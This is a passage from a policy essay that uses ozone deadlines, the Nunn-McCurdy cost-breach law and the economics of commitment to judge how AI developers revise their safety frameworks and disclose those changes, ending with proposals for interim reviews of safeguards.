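Los Angeles is the obvious case against deadlines with penalties. The longest deadline in the 1990 law ran out in November 2010, yet the American Lung Association's latest annual report counts an average of 159 unhealthy ozone days a year there. The association has ranked the city worst in the country for ozone in 26 of its 27 reports. This record shows that a deadline with penalties can't guarantee success. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalties helped, because the region's weather and geography make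 ozone unusually hard to control.

Late findings are a weakness in the design. The deadline for moderate areas under the 2008 limit was 20 July 2018, but EPA did not publish its final findings until August 2019, thirteen months later instead of six (EPA, 2019). Detroit waited even longer. *Sixth Circuit Upholds EPA's Exceptional Events Determination* (Cave, 2026) reports that the area's first deadline under the 2015 limit was August 2021, and that EPA found in February 2023 that Detroit had missed that deadline.

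A late finding delays the stricter duties but does not move the new deadline. By February 2023, two of the three years used to judge whether Detroit met its August 2024 deadline were over. Even an on-time finding would have come after the first year ended. An area can therefore move up twice before the duties from its first move have had much time to work, so repeated moves are weaker evidence of failure than they look. The Act lets citizens sue EPA when it misses a fixed date like this one, but a lawsuit also takes time.

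Areas also get new deadlines whenever EPA adopts a new limit. In *Final Rule To Implement the 8-Hour Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standard* (2004), EPA arranged to replace the 1990 limit with a new one. It would revoke the old limit in June 2005, five months before the original deadline for severe areas. The change did more than postpone the deadline, because the new limit was stricter and the rule included "anti-backsliding" provisions to keep up progress. The fees for missing the old limit also remained, since EPA was still writing guidance on them in 2010.

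EPA could not freely choose the new dates either. A federal appeals court had ruled that later ozone limits must use the same classes and deadlines, as EPA's *Rescinding Findings That the 1-Hour Ozone Standard No Longer Applies* (2000) explains.

### Smoke and foreign pollution

The main objection to automatic penalties is that a state may do everything right and still miss the limit because of ozone it did not cause. To address this, the Act lets EPA exclude readings from exceptional events such as wildfires, and a state can get relief if it would have met the limit without foreign pollution.

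Detroit has twice cited smoke from Canadian fires to explain high ozone readings. In May 2023, three months after moving the area up to the stricter "moderate" category, EPA excluded smoke-affected readings from June 2022 and declared that Detroit met the limit. The Sierra Club sued. In December 2025 a federal appeals court accepted the exclusion but cancelled Detroit's new status, because Michigan had never adopted the plant controls required in a moderate area. A state that misses a deadline therefore still has to meet the requirements that follow, even if its air has since improved.

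EPA then approved Michigan's second request, which covered readings from June 2023. In November 2026 it found that Detroit had met its August 2024 deadline after all (Headwaters Wire, *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline*, 2026). On 1 December, Headwaters Wire reported that EPA had again declared the area within the limit and approved a plan to keep it there until 2040 (*EPA redesignates Detroit area to attainment of 2015 ozone standards*, 2026).

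Leaving out smoky days is a reasonable way to judge Michigan's efforts, though people in Detroit still breathed the smoke. Because the result depends on each year's fourth-highest ozone day, leaving out a few days can decide whether an area passes. Karnofsky argued that heavy consequences give an AI developer a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. States have a similar reason to dispute readings, but EPA makes the decision, and outsiders can challenge it in court.

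Under the foreign pollution clause in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, an area's plants do not pay the fees if the state shows that the area would have met the limit without emissions from abroad. EPA must also approve a plan that would succeed without those emissions. For ozone, the clause waives the 17-year deadline and the one-year extensions instead of the rule that moves an area up a class. This is odd because a state would want to keep both the deadline and the extensions. The matching clauses for carbon monoxide and particles do refer to their rules for moving up, so Congress probably made a drafting mistake.

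In *Finding of Failure To Attain and Reclassification of an Area in Utah* (2024), EPA reclassified the Salt Lake City area from moderate to serious, which brings stricter duties. In April 2026 it proposed to reverse this because of pollution from sources outside the state's control, as Larsen and Davila (2026) report in *Trump admin helps Utah steer clear of worse air quality status*. The area would avoid the stricter duties and return to the moderate class, whose deadline passed in August 2024.

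Tim Davis, who heads Utah's environmental agency, told FOX 13 News that only 17 percent of the ozone emissions came from Utah (*Trump administration to rescind air quality ruling on Utah*). The Sierra Club's Utah chapter replied that most of the state's air pollution came from transport and local industry. Even if Davis's figure is right, it doesn't settle whether the area would have met the limit without foreign pollution, which is the test. Pollution from other American states does not count as foreign.

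### Attempts to change the law

Congress has tried to loosen the ozone rules before. In 2017 the House voted to delay the 2015 limit by eight years, the Associated Press reported in *House approves delay of Obama-era smog reduction mandate*, but the bill never became law. In January 2026 a House committee approved broader changes. One would let states accept fees where offsets are unavailable, and another would have EPA review its limits every ten years instead of five, according to Cress (2026), in *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*.

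The House passed the FENCES Act, a bill on foreign pollution, by 220 votes to 208 on 16 April, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Bill Excluding Foreign Emissions in Air Evaluations Passes House* (2026). A week later it passed another bill that would make EPA leave out more readings affected by controlled burns. Both bills still need the Senate's approval. The permitting bill that the House approved in December 2026 narrows four environmental laws, but the Los Angeles Times did not name the Clean Air Act among them in *House approves largest overhaul of permitting rules since clean energy era began* (2026).

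The Congressional Record (2026) prints the FENCES Act and the debate on it. Its sponsor, August Pfluger of Texas, called it a narrow correction that would stop EPA from penalising communities for pollution from Mexican cities and Canadian fires. Frank Pallone of New Jersey said it would give a free pass to states that were not even trying. The bill would count natural emissions from abroad as foreign pollution, and would let states cite foreign pollution before an area is first classed as over the limit. It would not correct the apparent drafting mistake about moving up a class.

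One part of the bill covers much more than foreign pollution. A severe or extreme area would owe no fees if the state showed that the area would have met the limit without emissions from outside it (even from the next county), an exceptional event, or vehicle emissions that the state could not control. Pallone's description is too sweeping, since the state would still have to carry out its plan and prove its case again at least every five years. But in a region where traffic causes most of the ozone, the plants might never have to pay.

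## US weapons programmes: keeping the original baseline

The Nunn-McCurdy Act makes cancellation the default for American weapons programmes that overrun their budgets badly enough, whereas a city that misses its ozone deadline gets more time and stricter rules. The defence secretary must cancel such a programme or certify to Congress in writing that it meets the conditions for continuing. The trigger is the cost of each unit, not lateness or danger. Congress later added a rule to stop the Pentagon from hiding an overrun by revising its estimate.

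Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy led the effort to pass the law in 1982, after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. At first it was mainly a reporting requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad public reaction to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. But when Nunn first proposed the reports, Senator John Tower compared them to closing the gate after the horse had gone.

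### Two baselines

At Milestone B, before full development begins, the Pentagon approves a programme's baseline goals for cost, schedule and performance. The law then requires it to compare the latest estimate of unit cost with the baseline, excluding general inflation. Unit cost is either the cost of buying the weapons divided by their number, or the same calculation with development and construction included. An overrun on either measure counts. The limits in the table come from the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

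| Rise in unit cost | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Over the current baseline | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Over the original baseline | 30 percent | 50 percent |

Until 2006 the law limited cost growth only against a programme's current baseline, which the Pentagon could revise. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". The Pentagon had reset the baseline of the F/A-22 fighter 14 times. In its report to Congress for 2003, it said the fighter's unit cost had fallen by 0.33 percent in the four months since the last reset. The cost had risen by 72 percent in the nearly twelve years since the original baseline. The Javelin anti-tank missile's unit cost had risen by 4 percent from its latest baseline and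 208 percent from its original one.

GAO did not object to setting new baselines. A manager can't spot new problems by comparing costs with a budget that everyone knows is impossible to meet. But Congress also needed a comparison with the original baseline, and the only cumulative figures the Pentagon gave it did not separate out inflation.

Take a programme with an original estimate of 100, a reset baseline of 130 and a new estimate of 152. The two overruns are

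$$\frac{152}{130}-1 \approx 17\% \qquad \frac{152}{100}-1 = 52\%$$

Measured against the reset baseline, the cost growth is a significant breach and requires only a report to Congress, but against the original baseline it is a critical breach and could lead to the programme's cancellation.

Under the old rule, the programme's estimated cost could have risen from 100 to 130 without a breach. It could have grown by 14 percent to 114 and, after the Pentagon reset the baseline, by another 14 percent, with each rise below the 15 percent limit. Four such rises, with a reset after each, would have put the cost 69 percent above the original estimate.

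The current baseline is still useful for catching sudden growth. If the baseline has moved from 100 to 110 and the estimate then jumps to 138, the programme is 25 percent over the current baseline, which is a critical breach. It is also 38 percent over the original baseline, but that is not enough to count as critical.

Congress added the original baseline in its defence act for the 2006 budget year. The next year's act defined that baseline as the first full estimate "without adjustment or revision". GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first under the new rule, and 13 of them were against the original baseline. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*, the F/A-22, by then renamed the F-22A, was more than 50 percent over its original baseline, but the change in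 the law did not make this a breach.

The Pentagon can still revise an original baseline after a critical breach. Without that exception, a programme whose cost had doubled would stay in critical breach however well its managers ran it afterwards. The exception seems reasonable because the Pentagon must complete a full review first.

### When the order shrinks

Unit cost can also rise for reasons other than poor management. The Pentagon once cut an order for small guided bombs from 24,000 to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the unit cost including development rose by 17 percent because the same fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs.

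Adjusting for changes in order size gave the Pentagon another way to report smaller overruns. In 2002 the unit cost of the Comanche helicopter had risen 62 percent in 27 months. The Pentagon left out the part it attributed to a smaller order and reported 18 percent, which was below the threshold for a critical breach. GAO found that without such adjustments, 19 programmes instead of 10 would have reported critical breaches between 2001 and 2003.

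Congress wrote a narrower exception in its act for the 2012 budget year. A programme in critical breach can keep its milestone approval if, without a cut in the order, its unit cost would have risen by no more than 5 percent over the current baseline or 10 percent over the original. The exception does not apply if the Pentagon cut the order because of rising costs, delays or trouble meeting the requirements. This is a good model for an escape clause because it sets numerical limits, excludes the most likely abuse and leaves the threat of termination in place.

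### What happens after a critical breach

The defence secretary first has to find the root cause of the overrun. The secretary must also estimate what the programme would cost as planned and with reasonable changes to the requirements, roughly what the alternatives would cost, and how much money other programmes would lose.

Since 2009 the law has presumed that the programme will end. To save it, the secretary has 60 days from the due date of the Pentagon's report on the breach to certify five things, which the U.S. Code lists in the same title:

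- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability to meet the military requirement.
- The Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) has found the new cost estimates reasonable.
- The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management can control the cost.

The secretary must send Congress the reasons for each statement along with the analysis of the cause. A programme that continues still loses its latest milestone approval. The Pentagon must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun and review it regularly. It must also approve the programme again before signing new contracts or extending existing ones. The official who grants milestone approvals can allow exceptions to avoid wasting resources during the restructuring.

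### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States has kept in silos for more than 50 years. The Pentagon gave Sentinel Milestone B approval in September 2020. The original cost estimate was about $77.7 billion, and the first missiles were due to be ready for use in 2029, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

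On 18 January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach in the Sentinel programme, which was then projected to cost about $160 billion. William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, led the review and certified in July that Sentinel met all five conditions. DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* put the cost of a "reasonably modified" programme at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 figure, and reported an expected delay of several years. Most of the cost growth came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them.

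LaPlante withdrew the Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. He also ran the review, certified the result and had authority over Sentinel's milestones, including its next approval. CAPE provided some independence by judging the cost estimates, but it too is part of the Pentagon.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, Representative John Garamendi, a longstanding critic of the missile, complained that the review had not covered whether the country needed to keep its land-based missiles at current levels. This is a real limit of the test, because an official can certify that nothing cheaper meets a requirement without asking whether the requirement is sensible.

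Despite the loss of approval, the Air Force and its contractors continued technical work on the missile and its launch systems throughout the restructuring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*. The Air Force Materiel Command reported that officials broke ground in Nebraska on a corridor for Sentinel's utilities on 24 June 2026, when the programme still had no new approval. The law allows existing contracts to continue, so the loss of approval restricts new commitments more than the programme itself.

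In February 2026 the Air Force said it would finish the restructuring and reach a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year, and that it now expected the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that GAO was more cautious that month. GAO put the cost at no less than $141 billion and found that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. Software development was behind schedule, and the Minuteman III might have to stay in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO also thought the breach had given the Air Force a chance to correct flaws in the design and the requirements.

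General Dale White, who oversees the Sentinel programme, told senators that the new cost estimate would be complete in the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that the figures were still not ready in September. That month, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the Air Force had stacked an inert missile and planned initial flight tests for 2027. Either the schedule has improved since GAO's report or the two dates refer to different tests.

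The new approval will also bring a new baseline. If the Pentagon sets it at $140.9 billion, replaces the original baseline too and keeps the number of missiles the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion. That is 25 percent over the new baseline but more than twice the 2020 estimate. Congress and the public would then have to compare costs with the 2020 estimate themselves, because the law would no longer require that comparison.

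### How often a breach ends a programme

GAO counted 39 critical breaches from 1997 to 2009. The Congressional Research Service lists 13 more from 2010 to 2015, plus one from 2009 that the Pentagon first classed as significant. Of these 53 breaches, the research service names four, about one in thirteen, that led to cancellation. The cancelled programmes were a naval missile defence system, an armed reconnaissance helicopter, a presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios.

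The count depends partly on which cancellations are attributed to a breach. GAO was unsure whether the breach had caused the cancellation of the presidential helicopter, and it listed four other programmes, including Comanche, with the same doubt. Counting all of those would give eight. Two of the four clearer cases came before Congress made termination the default in 2009, and two came after. There are too few cases to tell whether the default made any difference, but termination is still the exception.

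Critics see certification as a routine step. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, objects that the secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overruns or delays. Certification is easy because "essential to national security" has no measurable limit and the secretary is judging the department's own work. Some of the assurances have also proved wrong. Of the 47 programmes that breached between 1997 and 2009, 18 did so more than once, including one satellite programme that did so four times.

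Timing makes cancellation even harder. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 came after production had started, when much of the money had been spent. The secretary's certification can come 255 days after a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach. The Pentagon's Joint Staff has added an earlier warning so that programmes can act before they reach the limit, much like the buffers in some AI safety frameworks.

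The law may be useful even though it rarely leads to cancellation. Some weapons may be worth their higher price, and a programme that survives still has to be restructured. The threat of a breach may also discourage overruns. Breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). But the service's earlier report found that few analysts credited the law for the improvement. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better estimates may explain it.

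### From cost limits to safety promises

A weapon could arrive ten years late without a breach if its unit cost stayed within the limits. A delay of six months in a major milestone requires a report to Congress, but it does not threaten the programme with cancellation. The limits also do not measure safety. A manager might avoid a breach by cutting tests, which would make the weapon less safe.

The original-baseline rule would still be useful for AI safety frameworks, where targets can drift through a series of small changes. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard, for example, was only a little weaker than the one before it, but much weaker than the 2023 version. A developer could publish both comparisons with every revision. It couldn't copy the 50 percent limit, because a security standard is not a single number. Somebody would have to judge how much weaker the new wording was, although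 dates and test scores are easier to compare.

A fixed baseline also encourages cautious first promises. Congress hoped the rule would lead to more realistic estimates, since the Pentagon had often started programmes with figures far too low. An AI developer under a similar rule might promise less at the start, which would make its framework more reliable but could also leave it too weak.

AI rules could adapt the presumption of termination so that a missed safeguard keeps a developer's next stage closed unless a named person certifies specific facts by a set date. The Pentagon's record is a reason not to let the developer's own managers certify them, since they could declare a new model essential for keeping up with rivals as easily as an under secretary can declare a missile essential to national security.

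## How to tell a principled adjustment from a moved goalpost

A defence secretary can save a weapons programme that has badly overrun its budget, but only by certifying five things to Congress. Without that exception, the law would have ended some programmes that were worth their higher price. If the secretary could ignore the law without consequence, managers would have little reason to fear it. Economists have long debated the choice between fixed rules and discretion, often with central banks in mind, and some of their models help judge whether a changed promise was a fair adjustment.

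### Why good intentions are not enough

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would rather have no houses there, so it announces that it will not build levees. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the best choice left. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. It made a sensible decision at each point and still got the result it wanted to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out.

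Their main example was inflation. If workers expect stable prices, a government can lower unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. This happens even if officials are well informed, care about the future and want what the public wants.

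A promise to hold back an AI model until its safeguards are ready has the same weakness. By the time a safeguard turns out to be late, the developer has paid for the training and customers are waiting. A chief executive could make the promise sincerely and later have respectable reasons for breaking it. If managers expect to release the model anyway, they have less reason to put staff on the safeguard.

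Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, and a slow procedure for changing them except in emergencies. They suggested, as one possibility, that new tax and monetary rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. Two years is too long for frontier AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time, and the rules would be badly out of date when they took effect. A waiting period of a few months could still help, because it would make it harder for a developer to weaken a rule to fit a model it was about to release.

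### Paying to break a promise

A promise that is costly to break can work better than one that can't be broken or one that can be broken freely. Suppose a developer promises each year to delay its new model until the safeguards are ready. If people believe the promise, their trust is worth $5 million a year. In nine years out of ten, the delay costs $2 million. In the tenth there is an emergency, perhaps a wave of cyberattacks that only the new model can stop, and the delay costs $50 million. The table gives the totals over ten years, in millions of dollars. The last row includes a $10 million penalty for breaking the promise.

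| What the developer does | Value of trust | Cost of delays | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the promise | 50 | 68 | 0 | −18 |
| Decides afresh each year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it only when the penalty is cheaper | 45 | 18 | 10 | 17 |

A developer that decides each year whether to keep its promise to delay will never delay, because people have already chosen whether to trust it by then and delaying would only cost it money. People foresee this and don't trust it. With a $10 million penalty for breaking the promise, the developer delays in an ordinary year, when delay costs $2 million, and pays the penalty in an emergency, when delay would cost more than $10 million.

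Any penalty between $2 million and $50 million would have this effect. At $1 million, the developer would break its promise every year. Anthropic's policy had roughly this flaw, because amending it was easier than using its escape clauses.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, summarises a model of this kind that she published in 1992. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It can dismiss the banker, but doing so would damage it politically, so in ordinary times it leaves the banker alone. If a shock is large enough to make dismissal worthwhile, the banker sees this and gives way just enough to keep the job. The government then gets the flexibility it wants without the political damage of a dismissal.

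A safety officer who can block releases might behave the same way. If the chief executive could overrule the officer at a cost of $10 million, and a full delay would cost $50 million, the officer would probably agree to shorten the delay until it cost about $10 million. The company could then truthfully report that nobody had overruled its safety officer, but this would be weak evidence that the safeguards had held.

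Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, worried about letting governments that fix their exchange rate change it in a crisis. He argued that a cost to society as a whole can't by itself get officials to follow the best rule, so they have to bear some of it personally, for example through a salary cut, with the money going to the government budget.

He also found that an escape clause can leave a country much worse off than a fixed exchange rate with no exit. If workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. That raises unemployment, and then even a modest shock can push the government into devaluing. Something similar could happen with the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival produces a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Rivals that expect OpenAI to use the clause have less to gain by holding back, and if one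 of them produces such a model, the clause's condition is met.

### How a target drifts

A penalty for breaking a promise does little to stop people from weakening it slightly at every review. Suppose a safeguard needs a score of 100 on some test and has been stuck at 70. At each review, managers decide that the target was a bit unrealistic and close 30 percent of the gap. After $n$ reviews the target is

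$$70 + 30 \times 0.7^{n}$$

| Review | Target | Cut at this review | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | 30 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 84.7 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 77.2 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

After five reviews, the target has fallen from 100 to about 75. The shortfall has shrunk from 30 to 5, which a manager could present as steady progress, although the safeguard has not improved. Suppose managers had to explain any cut of more than 10 percent. If each cut were measured against the previous target, they would never have to explain one. Measuring from the original 100 would require an explanation at the second cut, which takes the total reduction past 10 percent. Congress closed the same kind of loophole when it added the original baseline to the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

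None of this proves bad faith. The original target may have been a guess, and 75 may be safe. If so, somebody should be able to argue for 75 in one step, with evidence that doesn't depend on the safeguard's score.

### Six tests, and where they mislead

**Was the ground for the revision stated beforehand?** If so, nobody made it up to excuse the missed deadline. The one-year ozone extension is a good example because its conditions are specific enough to show whether a state met them. England's four tests were also set months before the decisions, but stating a ground early does little good if it fits almost any decision. Good reasons can also be unforeseen. OpenAI was right to stop risky training after the Hugging Face incident, whether or not it had a rule for such a case.

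**Did new evidence change what is needed, or only what is convenient?** One test is whether the same evidence would have changed the requirement if everyone had been on schedule. England's vaccine data probably passes, since better protection makes a given number of infections less dangerous. The EU's missing standards are harder to classify. They made compliance more difficult, and perhaps impossible for some products, which can justify more time. But job applicants needed protection from biased software as much as before, so the missing standards can't show that less protection is enough.

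Accurate evidence can still mislead if people mistake its cause, as GPEI seems to have done when Pakistan's polio cases fell during the pandemic.

**Did the change come before the result was known?** Anthropic doubled the interval between its safety tests after finishing a round late. That looks worse than its decision to postpone the security study, which it announced ten days before the deadline. But insiders often know the result before the public does. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before the standard first applied, and it may already have known whether it could meet the old wording. A late change can also be fair. EPA left smoky days out of Detroit's ozone record after the readings were in, but it did so under a rule that already existed.

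**Is the original baseline still shown?** Showing it makes a series of small cuts much easier to spot. But comparison with the baseline alone can make a reasonable decision look like a failure. The Pentagon's small guided bombs, for example, seemed to be getting more expensive mainly because it had ordered fewer of them. Readers need the old figure and a note of what has changed since.

Another test is whether the people affected by a delay got anything in exchange. An area that gets more time to meet an ozone standard also gets stricter rules, which protect the same people who have to wait for clean air. The EU's new bans mostly protect different people from those its delay affects, so counting them as an exchange is misleading. Sometimes no exchange is needed. Anthropic stopped a routine check of training data that had found nothing its other reviews had missed, and if the check really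 was useless, it didn't need a replacement.

**Who decided, and can outsiders check?** In Lohmann's theory, a promise depends on an audience that can notice and punish a breach, and preferably recognise when one is justified. Voters can punish a government severely, but few follow the details, and the specialists who do have less power. Germany's central bank announced a money-supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained the misses to specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. AI developers also have a specialist audience, but so far it can do little more than criticise them.

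Asking whether outsiders can check a decision is misleading when a company makes a cautious decision in private. OpenAI may have been right to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders have less reason to give the company credit because they never got to test the model.

### What changelogs leave out

Anyone can look up Anthropic's old policies, but most people rely on the developer's own summaries of what changed rather than comparing two long documents line by line. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much those summaries leave out.

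The study covers the twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. It lists 43 framework texts, including files that a developer replaced without changing the version number, and nine companion documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven of the developers, and coded each as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or section, or new. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result.

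For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta listed in its changelog that a "High" rating now meant "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release", so Zhu counts that change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve, but reported only that it was adjusting the schedule to match regulations, which is a partial announcement. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. It weakened this to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation and did not include the change in its list of twelve.

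The strict definition counts a partly announced change as silent, while the lenient one counts a change as silent only if the published account doesn't point to it at all. The rates cover eight revisions and exclude xAI's four, because xAI published no account of them.

| Measure | Count | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent changes, strict | 252 of 392 | 64% | 59 to 69% |
| Silent changes, lenient | 118 of 392 | 30% | 26 to 35% |
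| Existing commitments weakened, removed or moved, among those that changed | 230 of 306 | 75% | 70 to 80% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, strict | 58 of 86 | 67% | 57 to 76% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, lenient | 27 of 86 | 31% | 23 to 42% |

The 75 percent figure covers all twelve revisions but leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Counting changes can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because that depends on how much the new commitments matter compared with the old ones.

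Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict definition, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient definition, the rates were almost equal, at 33 and 30 percent, so developers pointed to weakenings about as often but described them more vaguely. Zhu does not infer a motive, since changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

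Longer accounts were little more complete than shorter ones. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was the largest revision in the study. Of its 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were new. The company explained the end of its general pause at length, so Zhu counts that change as announced. But Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its security audit commitments now appeared only in a separate compliance document. It described the new schedule of Risk Reports without saying that it had dropped the requirement to test again after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up comparison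 of the old and new texts, for five other revisions but not for this one.

Anthropic had also loosened its promise to pause earlier, in October 2024, when it let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures if the full ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. The change was smaller than the one in 2026, because the interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance and version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some cases.

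The study's main weakness is that it relied on language models for coding and reliability checks. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass, including on Anthropic's own policy, and Claude models did all the repeat coding. Zhu, who had designed the rules, resolved the disagreements, and no other person coded the texts independently. The models agreed closely on which changes were material and whether those changes weakened a commitment, but much less on what a developer had announced. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two newer Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

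When Zhu re-examined the disputed codes, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Counting document sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent. It seems safe to say that developers do not clearly explain about half or more of their changes, but the share they hide completely is much less certain.

California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework. The EU's code of practice requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A developer can satisfy both requirements with general remarks. Zhu proposes that developers should also have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Otherwise an auditor who works from the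 latest version will take any commitment weakened without notice as the new baseline.

Developers could meet this duty with little effort, since they know what they have edited, and it would make drift much easier to see. Zhu's view that a redline would satisfy it automatically seems too generous. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, but Anthropic did not state the direction of two of them. The list also can't show whether a change was justified. Meta clearly announced its new rule for "High" models, but people can still disagree about whether the rule is safe.

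### The tests applied to the eight cases

The table covers one decision from each case. Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a decision can pass most of the tests but fail the most important one.

Several verdicts are open to dispute. Karnofsky sees Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as an overdue correction to an early draft, while critics see a broken promise. The verdict depends largely on whether rivals' behaviour counts as new evidence about what is needed. That behaviour may show that a unilateral pause would achieve less than Anthropic had hoped, but it doesn't make Anthropic's own models any safer, so the change lowered the target, though Anthropic was open about the main part of it.

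The Sentinel review followed the law, but that does not answer Representative Garamendi's complaint that its scope was too narrow. A rule can also be clear, public and decades old and still be unfair to the party that has to follow it. Wisconsin, for example, argues that the ozone rule holds it responsible for other states' pollution.

| Decision | Ground stated beforehand? | Did the need change? | Before the result? | Baseline shown? | Given in exchange | Can outsiders check? | Verdict |
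|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its general pause, 2026 | Partly | Disputed | Yes | Yes, but many changes unlisted | Risk Reports | Mainly the wording | Disputed: a lowered target, or an overdue correction |
| Anthropic retires its alignment goal, 2026 | Partly | For one part of the goal | No | Yes | Nothing | Very little | Close to a moved goalpost, but disclosed |
| OpenAI scraps the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unclear | No, the model fell short | No, after internal tests | Yes, the earlier model | Not needed for a cautious step | Very little | Probably principled, but unconfirmed |
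| EU postpones its high-risk duties, 2026 | No | No, but compliance was harder | After the standards were late, before the duties began | Yes | Bans that mostly protect other people | Yes | Disputed: stronger case for products than for stand-alone systems |
| GPEI extends its polio deadlines, 2024 | No | More time needed, same target | No | Yes | Nothing | Yes, but monitors can only advise | Disputed: an open extension without a convincing new plan |
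| England reopens, July 2021 | Yes, but vaguely | Yes | No | No | Faster vaccination during the hold | Partly, through published modelling | Disputed: a defensible decision with an overstated pass |
| Southeastern Wisconsin moves to the serious ozone class, 2024 | Yes | No, the limit stayed the same | Yes, under the 1990 law | Yes | Stricter rules | Yes, including in court | Principled, though Wisconsin disputes it |
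| The Pentagon keeps the Sentinel missile, 2024 | Yes | Not fully examined | The rule came before, the new estimate after | Yes, until a new one replaces it | Restructuring and a new review | Partly, through GAO and Congress | Disputed: within the rule, but the Pentagon judged itself |

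## Proposals for interim review of AI safeguards

An interim review is a planned check before the final deadline that can change the date, the measures or permission to continue. The polio programme's monitoring board foresaw missed deadlines but could not change a date or withhold money. In 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies proposed checks that would also come early and might have more power. How much a review can do depends on what triggers it, what evidence the reviewers see, who decides, what they may change, and what happens if they reach no decision.

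Suppose a developer has promised a safeguard by December. A calendar trigger starts a review on 1 September whatever the circumstances, but that review would miss a sharp improvement in the model in October. A capability trigger starts a review when a model reaches an agreed test score, so it works only if the test measures the capability reliably. An incident trigger requires no forecast, but it starts a review only after something has gone wrong. Each trigger covers some of the others' gaps, so a sensible regime would probably use all three.

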